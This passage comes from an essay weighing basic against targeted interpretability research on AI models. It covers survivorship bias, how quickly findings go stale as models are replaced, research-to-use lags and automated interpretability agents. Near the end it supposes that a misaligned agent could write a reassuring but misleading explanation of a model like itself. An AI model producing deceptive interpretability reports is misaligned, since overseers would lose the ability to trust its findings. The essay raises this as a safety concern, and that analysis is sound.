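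Ngo is probably right that nobody could have foreseen the uses of electricity. Maxwell's theory led to Hertz's experiments and then to Marconi's radio over about thirty years. But in Maxwell's day, a supporter of any other obscure subject could also have said that nobody could foresee its uses.

Potts compares doubting the need for theories in AI to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. The comparison assumes that the proposed theory will turn out as well as genetics did. Nelson points out that doctors still use effective drugs without fully knowing why they work, so a field can also make considerable progress before it has a good theory. Potts also lists four fields that people once considered irrelevant: theoretical physics, number theory, information theory and neural networks. The list includes only fields that later succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such fields fail.

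Suppose that 5 of 50 obscure fields eventually become important, and someone later lists those 5. The list would be the same if there had been 500 fields, although each field's odds would have been ten times lower. It shows that such successes happen, but not how often. OpenMind makes the related point that past surprises are no guide to how large a public science budget should be or how to divide it between fields.

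The National Academies argue that failed projects still train researchers, add to knowledge and sometimes redirect a field. The DeepMind team's disappointing work on SAEs did all three to some extent, since people who had learned to work with internals went on to build probes and investigate strange behaviour in real models. But failed targeted projects also train people, so this benefit doesn't favour either kind of research.

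### Where neural networks are different

Researchers can read every number inside a network, change one, run the same input again and then undo the change. Biologists can't do that with a mouse, and Galileo could observe Jupiter's moons but couldn't move them. Bau adds that researchers can also inspect every moment of a network's learning.

Complete access to a model's internals should remove much of the delay that slow experiments caused in other sciences. Working out what the numbers mean is still difficult, as the trouble with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows. Complete access helps targeted research at least as much as basic research, since probes also depend on it.

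Another difference weakens the case for seeking general understanding. Jupiter's moons were still there for other astronomers to study later, but developers replace their leading models within months. Suppose a new model appears every six months and a finding has a 90% chance of surviving each replacement. The finding has a 66% chance of still being true after two years, and only 15% after nine. If the chance of surviving each replacement is 99%, the chance after nine years is 83%. A long wait is therefore reasonable only for very general findings.

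The idea that models represent many concepts as directions has lasted through every generation since word vectors. But in the models that Heidari and colleagues examined, fine-tuning alone changed the exact direction that represents being tested. Targeted tools also go out of date, but developers can keep the labelled examples and quickly retrain the probe on the next model.

### How long the research takes

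The historical lags look alarming next to forecasts of AI progress. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team gave special weight to the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years. As of December 2026, that leaves one to four years.

| From research to use | Time |
|---|---|
| Hindsight, basic research on an assigned problem | about 9 years |
| Hindsight, some of the undirected research | 20 years or more |
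| TRACES, most non-mission research | more than 20 years |
| Removing gender from word vectors (2016) to steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 9 years |
| SAEs for language models (2023) to explaining emergent misalignment (2025) | about 2 years |
| Natural language autoencoders to use in audits before release (both 2026) | less than a year |

Research probably takes less time to become useful in AI than it did in the historical cases. Sherwin and Isenson found that even highly applied research often took 5 to 10 years to become a useful part of a weapon, because it had to be combined with many other advances. Adding a new probe to a model is far easier than adding a new guidance system to a missile.

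The last three rows have the opposite problem. They are a few successes that were easy to find because of this section's subject, and they leave out research that never becomes useful, since it has no lag to measure. They also show methods arriving quickly, but a full understanding of any large model is still far off.

AI can shorten the remaining work. The DeepMind team reports that agents already carry out some investigations of model internals for researchers. Fitting a nine-year lag into four years would require the whole process to run a little more than twice as fast, and a 20-year lag would require a fivefold speed-up. Some steps may not speed up at all. If AI could do six of the nine years' work ten times faster, but could not shorten the three years spent checking results and persuading companies to use them, the total would be 3.6 years. Doing the research a hundred times faster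 would save only about another half a year.

AI also speeds up the development of more powerful models, so faster interpretability research doesn't by itself raise *p*, the chance that understanding arrives in time. Suppose that at the present pace understanding is six years away and dangerous systems are four years away. If AI makes both kinds of research three times faster, understanding takes two years and dangerous systems take 16 months, so understanding still comes too late. It arrives first only if interpretability speeds up more than one and a half times as much as the rest of AI research.

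AI agents could help with interpretability research because they can study thousands of neurons in parallel on an existing model, without paying for a new training run. They can also score many of their own explanations by checking whether a description predicts when a neuron activates. Their help would matter most for the ambitious approach, where a full explanation of one large model would be too long for any team of people to write.

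But automation may help targeted tools even more, because progress on them is easier to score. The use of AlphaEvolve on Gemini's misuse probe is an early example. An agent told to "understand the model" has a vaguer goal and more ways to produce something that only looks right. If agents could build a good tool within days of a new problem appearing, researchers would also have less need to build general knowledge in advance.

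People also have to trust the agents. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie became more sympathetic to automated safety research after seeing AI label Claude's features, but he remained uneasy about leaving alignment research to a fully automated agent. A misaligned agent could write a reassuring explanation of a model like itself, and mistakes in such a long document would be hard to spot.

Developers could find out whether automated interpretability is keeping up with new models by timing agents on the same task for each one. The agents would have to explain a fixed share of the model well enough to pass a replacement test, and people would check a random sample of the explanations. If the task takes eight months and a new model arrives every six, developers will have replaced each model before its explanation is finished. If the time falls to two weeks, they could have the explanation before they decide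 whether to release the model.
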